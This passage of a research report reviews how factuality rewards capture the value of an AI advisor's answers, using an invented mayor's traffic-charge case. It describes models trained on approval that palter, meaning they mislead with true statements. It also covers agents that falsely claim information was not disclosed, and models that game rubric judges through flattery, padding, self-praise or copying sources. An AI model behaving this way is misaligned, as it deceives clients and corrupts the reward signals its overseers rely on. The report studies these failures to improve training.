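FActScore did no better than chance, as one would expect from a method that checks each claim alone. DoveScore, the team's own checker, separates events from lasting descriptions and verifies both. It then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source, and lowers the events' part of the score for each pair in the wrong order. With the same language model, DoveScore did almost 15 points better than FActScore, but only 1 point better than simply asking the model to judge the whole text.

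A language model wrote these stories, and the checkers ran on models that are now old, so checkers that use newer models may do better. MontageLie is also partly a test of extraction. A shuffled story at least implies that one event came after another, and an extractor that kept the order of events could turn this into a checkable claim. Zheng and colleagues did not test extractors that try to keep this order, such as VeriFact.

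Better extraction would not catch misleading omissions, though. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fund advisor who says that the fund "has demonstrated strong returns" but leaves out its high risks. The team reused the simulated shopping task from their earlier work on sycophancy, in which training for immediate customer satisfaction had made the advice worse. Another language model labelled each answer for paltering, unverified claims, vague qualifiers ("weasel words") and empty rhetoric.

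All four became more common after the training, and paltering rose most, by 57.8 per cent. The team then estimated how much each habit reduced the value of what the customer chose, holding the other three constant.

| Habit | Effect on the customer's outcome before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | No clear effect |
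| Empty rhetoric | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A claim-level fact check covers unverified claims but not paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, although paltering did more damage after training. Paltering rose much less in the team's other tests, by 7.9 per cent across 100 kinds of AI assistant and 4.1 per cent on political questions. The trained models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024. People disagreed strongly about the labels, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale like the one above, though the labelling model matched the majority view in 70 to 90 per cent of cases.

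A model can also flatter readers by selecting true facts that suit them. When Liang and colleagues added a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint to political prompts, the share of answers that contained paltering rose from 0 to 19 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and reached 25 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is the closest available evidence on whether models select facts this way. It is indirect, because a stated viewpoint may work as an instruction to argue for one side, and the paltering labels have the weakness just described.

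An advisor trained on both approval and factual precision may be more prone to flattering the mayor with true but one-sided claims than one trained on approval alone, because the fact check penalizes only false claims. Liang and colleagues did not train with a factuality reward, so whether flattery would shift in this way is still an open question.

Omissions are common even in answers with few false claims. Eswaran and colleagues checked individual claims and also counted seven kinds of failure that such checks don't reliably catch. Depending on the model, 10 to 17 per cent of answers left out a risk or mechanism that the reader needed, and 10 to 16 per cent misread the question or answered only part of it. One model, asked which influencers were promoting new tokens, listed names without warning that some of the promotion might be undisclosed advertising.

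A language model counted the failures, and the team reports that it identified them with 93 per cent accuracy. That figure may overstate how well it detects failures. No type of failure appeared in more than 17 per cent of any model's answers, so a classifier that never reported one would also be right most of the time.

NewsBench scores framing separately from facts. Its neutrality rules depend on the type of question, and one forbids one-sided framing disguised as nuance. When an answer breaks the rules, the direction of its political lean depends partly on what it omits. A good factual score was a poor guide to framing. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the four models tested, with 91 per cent of its answers free of false claims, but only 75 per cent passed on neutrality. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on neutrality 82 per cent of the time, but only 59 per cent of its answers were free of false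 claims.

The experts agreed more about neutrality (0.72) than about the truth of individual claims (0.39). Agreement scores can differ between tasks for many reasons, but this result is evidence against the idea that framing is too subjective to judge. However, the benchmark covers only the American left and right, and the full rules are proprietary. Neutrality is also the wrong target for much of an advisor's work, since the mayor has asked for a recommendation. The mayor needs an answer that includes the strongest facts against its own advice.

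### Checking an interpretation through its premises

A defender of the reward could reply that interpretive claims rest on facts, so checking those facts covers much of the judgement. This is a good argument, at least for claims about cause. The findings below are invented.

| Premise of claim 9 | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic in Eastmere was steady before the charge | Its traffic counts for the three years before | It rose or fell by less than 1 per cent a year |
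| Traffic held steady in similar cities without a charge | Their counts over the same period | It fell by 6 per cent on average |
| No large roadworks kept drivers away | Eastmere's roadworks register | None in the centre |
| Drivers found other ways to travel | Eastmere's bus passenger counts | Bus trips rose by 8 per cent |

The verifier can check all four premises, and the second is false. If Eastmere's traffic would otherwise have followed the trend in the similar cities, it would have fallen by 6 per cent anyway, which leaves about 9 of the 15 points for the charge. Economists call this comparison difference in differences. It supports the claim that the charge probably caused a little more than half of the drop, which is better founded and more useful to the mayor than "the charge caused the drop".

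The reward does not score the step from the premises to the conclusion. If the extractor leaves out the conclusions, an answer that reports all the findings correctly and then attributes the whole drop to the charge has the same factual precision as one that attributes 9 points to it. The reward also does not score the choice of premises. An advisor that reports steady traffic before the charge, no roadworks and more bus trips, but never mentions the other cities, makes a misleading case from three true premises.

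The argument is also weaker for claims that are not about cause and effect. Polls from other cities are evidence about whether opposition will fade, but the mayor's city may differ from them. Fact checking can show that a charge is legal and affordable, but whether to risk an election over it depends on what the mayor wants.

*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) proposes tests for the gap between checked facts and a conclusion in humanities scholarship. Jing starts from an imagined history report. Its citations are all real and its facts all check out, but it copies its main causal judgement from another historian. It doesn't examine the evidence against that judgement or explain why the judgement applies to the present question. Jing is concerned with what happens when others treat the report as an established interpretation because it passed its checks.

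Suppose an aide reads that the advisor's answer scored 88 per cent on a fact check and writes in a briefing note, "Fact-checked analysis shows that the charge cut Eastmere's traffic." Jing lists five conditions that must all hold before we can say a limited check was wrongly taken as proof of the whole.

1. The original check was sound. The verifier did confirm that traffic had dropped by 15 per cent.
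2. The later claim is stronger. The aide's note is about a cause.
3. The check is the main reason for believing the later claim. The note offers no reason except that the analysis is "fact-checked".
4. Nobody has added evidence or argument to match the stronger claim. The aide has not looked at other cities.
5. The limits of the check no longer restrain the claim. The note doesn't mention that the check covered only the figures.

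The note meets all five conditions. To test the last one, Jing suggests putting the original limits back and asking whether the claim would have to be narrowed. Here it would have to be narrowed to the statement that traffic fell after the charge began. With the comparison of cities added, the fourth condition no longer holds, and the aide could fairly write that the charge probably caused more than half of the drop, since the comparison supports that claim and the 88 per cent does not.

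A verifier makes the same mistake as the aide if it marks claim 9 as supported because traffic did fall. In a training run, it could repeat that mistake thousands of times without anyone reading the results.

Jing also lists five public requirements that make an interpretation easier to challenge and correct. The table applies them to the causal claim.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the claim about Eastmere |
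|---|---|
| State the materials, their versions and whether others can access them | Link to Eastmere's counts and those of the similar cities, with dates, and say which cities the advisor left out and why |
| Keep facts, system outputs and interpretations separate | Label the 15 and 6 per cent as published figures, the 9 points as the advisor's calculation, and the cause as a judgement |
| Make failure, downgrading and withdrawal possible | Say that the claim falls if revised counts show traffic dropping before the charge |
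| Record the scope of the evaluation and update it | Note that the check covered the figures on a given date, and repeat it if the list of similar cities changes |
| Name who makes, explains and can withdraw the judgement | Identify an official in the transport department who has reviewed the claim and can correct it |

The original answer meets none of these. An advisor could learn to meet the first two, and software could check much of the result, such as whether a link leads to the counts. The last one requires a person or institution with the authority to withdraw the claim, so the advisor can't meet it by writing better answers.

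Jing states that the requirements do not guarantee that an interpretation is true, and the paper contains no benchmark or experiment. Two careful readers could apply the requirements to the same claim and still disagree about whether the cities are similar enough.

A language model could also learn to imitate the record of how work came about. Jing notes that a model can write a software project's tests, comments and change records, so these can become part of the work's polished appearance. An advisor rewarded for saying what evidence would change its conclusion will learn to say it, and Jing warns that stated limitations mean little if they never alter the claim. To check whether they do, an auditor could give the advisor revised counts in which Eastmere's traffic was already falling before the charge, ask the mayor's question again, and see whether it attributes less of the drop to the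 charge.

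## How much of an advisor's value the reward captures

A developer can use three figures to measure how much of an advisor's value a fact-checking reward captures. The share of claims scored is the fraction of an answer's claims that the verifier can check. The share of quality explained is how closely factual scores correlate with the quality of the analysis. The share of decisions changed is how often correcting the facts would lead the client to act differently.

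The share of claims the reward can score can be very different from the share of the advice's value it captures. The reward can score the eight checkable claims of the 12 in the mayor's answer, or 67 per cent. But the bus figure is only one claim and could reverse the decision, while a small error in the number of cars probably wouldn't.

### The share of claims scored

Luo and colleagues studied investment memos written by four AI agents. Each agent wrote 360 memos, one per quarter for each of 30 companies over three years. The agents worked only from a bundle of each company's official documents, and the verifier checked their claims against the same bundle.

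| Agent | Claims per memo | Verified | Partially verified | Unverified | Refuted | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 47.4% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 37.3% | 42.5% | 10.6% | 1.3% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 45.8% | 35.5% | 7.9% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 44.0% | 37.4% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 10.6% |

The last column shows that a reward could in principle score more than four fifths of a memo. It could score a smaller share of real investment advice. According to *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a professional research report also gives a recommendation, the reasoning behind it and financial projections. The instructions for the memos, by contrast, ruled out ratings and price targets, allowed causal language only where the documents supported it, and limited the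 conclusion to one of three tones (constructive, mixed or cautious).

The number of claims labelled "not applicable" is also a poor measure of how many judgements a memo contains. In a Codex memo on the retailer Home Depot, the verifier gave 11 of 47 claims this label. One was the memo's main conclusion, that the investment view is "constructive", but about half were disclaimers, such as a statement that the memo uses only files from the target quarter. The verifier partially verified the claim that gross margin affects operating income when sales growth is modest, because it had found related evidence, even though that claim is closer to a judgement than any of the disclaimers.

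Partially verified claims create a larger uncertainty. The verifier marked only 39 to 49 per cent of all claims as verified or refuted. It marked another 27 to 42 per cent as partially verified, usually because the evidence backed the main statement but not every detail. Leaving out the claims that don't apply, the precision of Claude's memos is 87 per cent if partially verified claims count as supported and 41 per cent if they don't. A developer's choice of how to count them would affect the reward far more than the handful of judgements would.

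### Few wrong claims, many faulty memos

The verifier refuted fewer than 2 per cent of each agent's claims, yet roughly four in ten memos contained at least one refuted claim. A reader who knows these rates still can't tell which memos contain one, or which of a memo's roughly 50 claims to distrust.

Some of this is simple arithmetic. If each of *n* claims had the same independent chance *p* of being refuted, the chance that a memo contained at least one would be

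1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Luo and colleagues give the formula but don't use it for prediction, since errors may cluster. Putting each agent's averages into it shows how much the errors cluster. For Claude, *p* is 0.0128 and *n* averages 49.8, which gives 47 per cent.

| Agent | Memos with a refuted claim | Predicted by the formula | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 36.9% | 68% | 3.02 |
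| Claude | 40.6% | 47% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 40.3% | 43% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 41.1% | 47% | 1.54 |

DeepSeek's errors were spread across its memos almost as evenly as random errors would be. Codex's errors were heavily concentrated. 25 of its memos had six or more refuted claims each, and no other agent had more than one such memo.

The verifier refuted seven claims in the Home Depot memo, but several repeat the same mistake. The memo states in three sections that the company did not disclose its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release puts it at 0.8 per cent. A wrong figure for sales per square foot accounts for two more refuted claims. The same figure appears in the memo's table of metrics, where the verifier marked it partially verified.

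Codex claimed 132 times that a company had not disclosed something it had in fact disclosed. These false statements make up a third of its refuted claims. Qwen made two, and the other agents made none. The agents were instructed to say when information was unavailable, and many factuality rewards also encourage a model to admit ignorance. A developer who uses such a reward therefore has to make sure that the verifier searches for information the model says is unavailable. Otherwise, an advisor could earn the full reward by falsely telling the mayor that the bus operator doesn't publish its passenger counts.

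Average factual precision does not show whether errors are concentrated in a few memos or spread across many. Suppose two advisors each write 100 memos of 50 claims, and each makes 60 errors. One makes a single error in each of 60 memos, and the other makes six errors in each of ten memos. Both have an average precision of 98.8 per cent, but the first advisor's clients get 40 error-free memos and the second's get 90. The all-or-nothing reward described earlier would average 0.4 for the first advisor and 0.9 for the second.

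The true error rate is probably higher than the refuted rate. Luo and colleagues checked 200 "refuted" labels by hand and confirmed 188. They also describe a check of 142 "verified" labels, but the preprint has placeholders where the results should be. If 2 per cent of the verified claims were wrong, each memo would contain 50 to 80 per cent more errors than the refuted claims alone.

An investment practitioner who read some of the memos also found claims about events after the reporting period stated as fact. The verifier is likely to label such a claim unverified, because nothing in the documents contradicts it, even if the memo's whole outlook depends on it.

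### The share of quality explained

If accurate answers also tended to be well argued, a factuality reward could improve analysis without scoring it. Researchers can test this with benchmarks that grade facts and analysis separately.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 50 expert-level report-writing tasks. A language model graded each report from 1 to 10 on five aspects of quality, including the soundness of the analysis, using 101 fixed questions and an expert's notes for each task. Separate software extracted the claims and checked them against the pages the report cited. This produced one score for information integrity, which covers how well the sources support the claims, and another for whether there were enough good sources.

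The correlation between information integrity and analytical soundness is −0.26 across the 16 systems and 0.07 among the eight that could search the web. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Model, with reasoning | Integrity without search | With search | Analysis without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.14 | 5.10 | 5.32 | 4.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.27 | 6.92 | 5.70 | 5.14 |
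| GPT-5.2 | 2.11 | 5.57 | 6.21 | 6.05 |

Search raised integrity by 3.5 to 4.7 points, but analysis got slightly worse. Han and colleagues suggest that bringing in varied outside material can leave the problem less clearly defined and the argument less clearly structured.

The overall DEER score is the plain average of seven dimensions, so we can estimate how much a perfect factuality reward could add. Perfect integrity scores would have given the eight systems with search 12 to 19 per cent of the points they were missing. Perfect scores for analysis and for doing what the user asked would have given them 36 to 41 per cent. These shares depend on the equal weights, which a client might not agree with. The correlations are also between averages for whole systems, so they can't show how often a false claim ruins the argument in a particular report.

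*Deep FinResearch Bench* is closer to real advice. Haque and colleagues at JPMorganChase had four AI research agents write reports on 25 large American companies, following the structure of reports that professional analysts had published before the companies' quarterly results. GPT-5 graded the analysis from 1 to 4. In a small trial, it agreed with human experts in 80 per cent of paired comparisons. The team also checked each claim against the page it cited and later compared the recommendations with share prices.

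| Author of the reports | Analysis, out of 4 | Claims that the cited page supports | Buy or sell advice right after 3 months | Right after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent | 2.02 | 86.0% | 63.3% | 76.9% |
| Perplexity's agent | 2.12 | 75.6% | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| Google's Gemini agent | 2.31 | 69.6% | 72.7% | 61.9% |
| xAI's Grok agent | 2.02 | 53.2% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| Professional analysts | 2.84 | – | 64.5% | 53.3% |

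Gemini's agent had the best analysis of the four but came third on facts. OpenAI's came first on facts but tied for the weakest analysis with Grok's, which supported far fewer of its claims. The correlation between the analysis and fact scores is almost exactly zero. Four agents are too few to establish much, and all four ran on models from 2025, but the result agrees with DEER's.

The picture is less clear for medical advice. HealthBench, a set of health questions that OpenAI uses to test its models, grades answers against written criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists five groups of criteria: accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication and following instructions. Accuracy includes signalling uncertainty when the evidence is unclear, which checking claims separately would mostly miss. Completeness covers whether an answer leaves out risks or next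 steps, which a precision score doesn't measure.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. The model's HealthBench score also fell, from 50.4 to 48.2 overall and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions, so factual accuracy and overall quality got worse together. But the answers were 12 per cent shorter, and omissions may explain part of the fall, even though OpenAI adjusts the main score for length.

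Small changes in such scores can also come from how a company runs its tests. OpenAI revised the HealthBench results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 19 days after publication because of a misconfigured evaluation, according to the card's change log.

### The share of decisions changed

A client cares less about a report's grades than about what happens after following its advice, which the last two columns of the investment table roughly measure. Haque and colleagues treated a report's estimate of a share's fair value as "buy" advice if it was at least 10 per cent above the current price and as "sell" advice if it was at least 10 per cent below. They ignored estimates in between.

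After six months, the four agents ranked in the same order as they did on facts, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence that accurate facts lead to good advice. The order was different after three months, when Gemini's agent was ahead and OpenAI's was third. With only four agents, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Each percentage is also based on at most 50 reports, so a figure near 70 has a margin of error of about 13 points or more.

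The professional analysts did worst after six months, although their analysis was the best and their financial forecasts were the most accurate overall. Share prices depend on much that no report could foresee, and in a rising market "buy" is usually right whatever the reasoning. The agents also wrote their reports after the professional ones had appeared, and sometimes after the company had announced its results. They were told to ignore anything newer than the professional report, and almost all their citations complied, but they may have read newer material without citing it. This evidence can't show whether better facts or better analysis leads to better investments.

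The simulated shopping task described in the previous section measured outcomes more directly. Before the model was trained on customer approval, unverified claims did slightly more damage than misleading truths, but afterward they did much less. How much factual accuracy matters therefore depends on the advisor's other behavior, and a model trained to please may do much of its harm without saying anything false.

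A developer can estimate the share for a particular decision by asking how likely each part of the answer is to be wrong, and how likely correcting it is to change the client's mind. The numbers below are invented for the mayor's question.

| Part of the answer | Chance that it is wrong | Chance that the truth would change the decision | Decisions changed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare places on the buses | 20% | 50% | 10 |
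| The council's legal power | 2% | 100% | 2 |
| Installation cost | 5% | 20% | 1 |
| One of the other five checkable claims | 25% | 4% | 1 |
| The cause of Eastmere's drop in traffic | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Whether Eastmere is a fair comparison | 30% | 30% | 9 |
| Whether opposition will fade | 40% | 20% | 8 |
| What matters most to the mayor | 20% | 50% | 10 |

The checkable claims make up 67 per cent of the claims but account for only 14 of the 46 changed decisions, or 30 per cent. The bus figure alone accounts for 10 of the 14. Adding up the errors as if they never occurred together slightly overstates the total. If every claim had the same weight, most of the reward would depend on facts that hardly affect the outcome.

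An experiment could replace these guesses. The developer would give some officials the advisor's original answer, others the same answer with its facts corrected, and others a version in which an expert had corrected only the judgements. Comparing the groups' decisions would show how much each kind of correction matters. Detecting a change from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of officials who choose the charge would take nearly 400 people per group. Students could stand in for officials, but they might not weigh an election the way a mayor does.

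### How many facts are still wrong

The value of a factuality reward also depends on how many errors remain, and published error rates range from under 1 per cent to over 90. The news site Aigazine reported that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, about 0.8 per cent of its claims were wrong and 5.8 per cent of its answers contained at least one major error.

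Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested the same model in *HalluHard* on much harder questions about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines. They told each model to cite a source for every factual claim, asked two follow-up questions, and had software read the full sources, including PDFs. A claim failed if its source didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed information. The table gives the share of claims that failed.

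| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |

Much of the gap comes from how errors are defined. In HalluHard, a true claim fails if the model attributes it to the wrong page. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 gave faulty references for 7 per cent of its claims about research, but the content of 29.5 per cent did not match the source. The software that judged the claims agreed with human annotators on 88 per cent of them, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93 per cent.

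A model's error rate also depends on the subject, and the mayor's bus service is a little-known one. The GPT-5 family gets about 1 per cent of claims wrong on LongFact, an older set of questions on well-documented topics, even without web access. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure works of art and research papers, and about others they had invented. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented ones but guessed about the obscure ones. The team thinks a real but little-known subject leaves just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess.

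Clients also ask follow-up questions, and the error rate in the three fields rose as the conversation went on. Depending on the model, 3 to 20 per cent of the wrong references in a first answer were repeated in later answers. A reward that scores only first answers gives the model no training on these repeats.

The agents that wrote the investment memos made far fewer plain errors, probably because they were given the right documents. The agents in *Deep FinResearch Bench* had to find their own, and 11 to 34 per cent of their claims did not appear in the source they cited. The two studies define errors differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that there are fewer errors for the reward to correct when an advisor has good documents. The experiment with documents in *Only Say What You Know* suggests the same.

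The models tested in HalluHard date from late 2025 and are several releases old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked first on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall and invented answers, with a score of 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) concludes that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recall.

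Newer models don't always make fewer errors. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when answering from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Whether that is a step back depends on how much a wrong answer harms the client.

### A precondition or a minor share

One view is that everything else in good advice depends on the facts being right. If an advisor says the buses have room for 6,000 passengers when they have room for only 1,500, even excellent reasoning from that figure will mislead the mayor. Clients also can't correct the error, because a false figure looks just like a true one. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of an advisor's quality comes from facts, since the rest depends on them.

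The opposing view is that facts are a small and shrinking part of what clients pay for. In DEER, a perfect integrity score would recover less than a fifth of the points that systems with web search lose. Accuracy hardly correlates with analysis in either benchmark. On ordinary questions, the best models already get about 99 per cent of claims right. On this view, most of the remaining value lies in comparisons, forecasts and recommendations, which the reward doesn't score.

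The two views are compatible, because how much facts matter depends on the current error rate. Suppose advice is sound only if three decisive facts are right and the judgement built on them is good. Suppose also that the judgement is good 60 per cent of the time. The table compares an advisor that gets 30 per cent of decisive facts wrong, roughly the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with search in HalluHard, with one that gets 1.5 per cent wrong, roughly the refuted rate in the memos.

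| Error rate for each decisive fact | Sound advice now | After cutting factual errors by two thirds | After raising good judgement to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| 1.5% | 57% | 59% | 67% |

For the first advisor, a factuality reward that worked this well would double the share of sound advice, and better judgement would barely help. For the second, the reward would add 2 points and better judgement would add 10. The model assumes that errors in facts and judgement are independent, but in practice an advisor that gets the bus figure wrong will probably also misjudge how easily drivers can switch, which makes correct facts more valuable than the table suggests.

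A developer can't tell which row applies from the average error rate across all claims, because the decisive facts are often local and obscure. Someone who knows the city would have to take a sample of answers, mark the three decisive facts in each, and check them. Twenty answers would be enough to tell the rows apart, because their 60 decisive facts would contain about 18 errors in one case and one in the other.

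## Adding rewards for reasoning and judgement

A developer who wants to train on an advisor's judgement as well as its facts needs a second score and a way to join it to the first. The usual way is a weighted sum. If *F* is the fact score, *J* the judgement score and *w* the weight on facts, the reward is

*w* · *F* + (1 − *w*) · *J*

Meta's relevance term was a small addition of this kind. The alternative is a gate, where the answer gets its judgement score only if its facts pass a test, and gets nothing if they fail.

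### A sum or a gate

Suppose the advisor writes three new versions of the answer to the mayor, each with eight checkable claims. The scores are invented.

- **Clean facts, poor recommendation.** Every fact is right, but the advisor tells the mayor to bring in the charge next month, when the buses can take only 1,500 more people. The judge gives this recommendation 0.4 out of 1.
- **Small error, sound recommendation.** The advisor says that traffic has slowed by 16 per cent, when the figure is 18, and recommends buying buses before starting the charge. The judge gives it 0.8.
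- **Wrong bus figure.** The advisor says that the buses have room for 6,000 and argues well from there for starting soon. The judge has not seen the passenger counts, so it also gives this version 0.8.

| Version | *F* | *J* | Sum, *w* = 0.5 | Sum, *w* = 0.8 | Gate on all facts | Gate on decisive facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean facts, poor recommendation | 1.000 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
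| Small error, sound recommendation | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wrong bus figure | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, the version with clean facts scores 0.4 + 0.6*w* and the version with the small error scores 0.8 + 0.075*w*. They tie at *w* = 0.76, and the version with the sound recommendation wins only below that weight. When each of two answers leads on one score, they tie where *w* equals the gap in judgement divided by the sum of both gaps, here 0.4/(0.4 + 0.125). The sound recommendation wins at equal weights because the judgement scores differ by more than three times as much as the fact scores. If the judge had scored the two versions only 0.2 apart, the tie would fall at *w* = 0.62. A developer should check how widely both scores vary among real answers before choosing a weight.

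The fact score counts every claim equally, so no weighting of it can distinguish the small error from the wrong bus figure. A gate on decisive facts can, but someone first has to mark which facts are decisive.

If the verifier wrongly rejects a fact, a gate removes the answer's entire reward. With a gate on all facts, every answer in a group may also score 0, as with the all-or-nothing reward. The developer can reduce this problem by giving a failed answer −1 for each wrong decisive fact, so that fixing one of two errors still raises the score.

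Gates work best when the test is rarely wrong. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a model that compares reports. The model earned −1 if software couldn't read its output, regardless of the content. Otherwise, it earned 1 for picking the right report and −0.5 for picking the wrong one.

An advisor can also pass a gate that checks the bus figure by never mentioning buses. The judgement score therefore has to depend on whether the answer deals with buses, and a plain rating out of ten doesn't guarantee that.

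### Expert rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to one question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each training question, based on a reference answer, and to label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second model judged whether an answer met each criterion. With the team's weights, part of a rubric for the mayor's question might look like this:

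| Criterion | Label and weight | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Says whether the buses can carry the drivers who give up their cars | Essential, 1.0 | Recommendation |
| Says how much of Eastmere's drop the charge probably caused, and why | Essential, 1.0 | Cause |
| Names a difference between the two cities that could change the result | Important, 0.7 | Comparison |
| Gives evidence of how opposition changed in other cities | Optional, 0.3 | Forecast |
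| Does not present a forecast as certain | Pitfall, 0.9 | Forecast |

A rubric can cover all four kinds of interpretive claim, but it can check only how the answer handles them. It cannot establish today, for example, that opposition will fade.

The choice between a sum and a gate comes up again in scoring pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues award points for each pitfall avoided. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) allows negative weights and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trained models on questions about images, gives partial credit for the positive criteria but cancels all of it if the answer commits a pitfall.

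| Answer | Avoided pitfall earns points | Pitfall subtracts points | Pitfall cancels everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Meets both essential criteria, avoids the pitfall | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Meets both essential criteria, commits the pitfall | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0 |

The formula that rewards avoidance gives an empty answer almost a quarter of the marks. For an AI advisor, the better default is to subtract points for errors and cancel the whole score only for the few that would make the advice dangerous.

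Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, with GRPO. They compared several rewards on 1,000 held-out questions from HealthBench, the medical test described earlier.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same rating, made against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
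| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by a model that was given a good reference answer did as well as rubrics written by people, so experts' time may be better spent writing reference answers than lists of criteria. A fixed set of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics specific to each question. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. The team found fixed weights easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

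GPT-4o-mini, a small model, judged the answers in both training and the test, so part of the gain may come from learning to fit its scoring biases. The multiple-choice science questions are better evidence, since those biases matter little there. On those questions, the relative gain over the plain rating was up to 7 per cent, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

Shao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes cited reports. They let the rubrics change during training:

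1. Before training, software searches for each question, and a language model writes a first set of criteria from what it finds.
2. At each step, the model in training writes several reports. The rubric writer reads them all, along with the searches behind them, and adds criteria for strengths the rubric had missed and for faults it sees.
3. Software drops added criteria on which all the reports score the same and keeps those that separate the reports best.

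Criteria for faults can catch reward hacking as it appears. The team's example is a model that copies its sources word for word to raise its citation score. Citations, searching and formatting earn separate rewards.

The starting model, given the same search tools, averaged 31.9 across four tests. Its average rose to 53.9 after supervised training and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning accounted for about a third of the gain and took 27,000 hours of processor time. OpenAI's much larger research agent averaged 64.9, though it answered only a sample of the questions on two of the tests. All four tests also use rubrics, so they show that rubric training raises rubric scores on new questions, but they don't measure whether a client would make better decisions.

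In training on advice, the rule for keeping criteria can miss errors that every sampled answer shares. If every sampled answer claims that the charge caused all of Eastmere's drop, the rule discards a criterion against that claim because it doesn't distinguish between the answers. Training can then correct the error only once some answer happens to avoid it.

#### How models fool a rubric judge

A model in training can learn to exploit the habits of the model that judges it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked models during rubric training on medical and science questions and scored them with both the training judge and a stronger one. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Removing a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at every step worked best against this, because the criteria the model had to satisfy kept changing.

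*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The biases include favoring long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. An advisor might write, "This recommendation weighs all the main risks", and get the points for weighing risks even if it hasn't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites early reports of models that fooled judges with wordy evaluations of their own work.

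Rubrics also tend to list what an answer must contain without penalizing padding. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a precision objective against reward hacking and compares it with a simpler fix, adding two generic criteria to every rubric. The first requires every part of the answer to be necessary, and the second requires every claim to be correct. A judge without evidence can't apply the second criterion to the bus figure, which is a good reason to keep checking claims separately.

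Perhaps the most useful idea for recommendations comes from *MetaRubric* (2026). It pairs each question with a copy in which one relevant fact is different, such as a person's age, and gives each version its own rubric. A developer could ask the mayor's question twice, once with documents showing 1,500 spare bus places and once with 6,000. An advisor that always recommends the charge would satisfy only one of the two rubrics. To score well on both, it has to take the number of spare bus places into account.

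### Checking that the conclusion follows

An advisor can state true facts and a sensible recommendation without connecting them. Zhao, Huan and colleagues built *ReportLogic* to measure that connection. *ReportLogic* draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a warrant is the reason the evidence supports the claim. In the mayor's case, the evidence is that Eastmere's traffic dropped after the charge, and the claim is that a charge would cut traffic here too. The warrant is that the two cities are alike in the ways that matter. A good answer states the warrant so that the mayor can dispute it.

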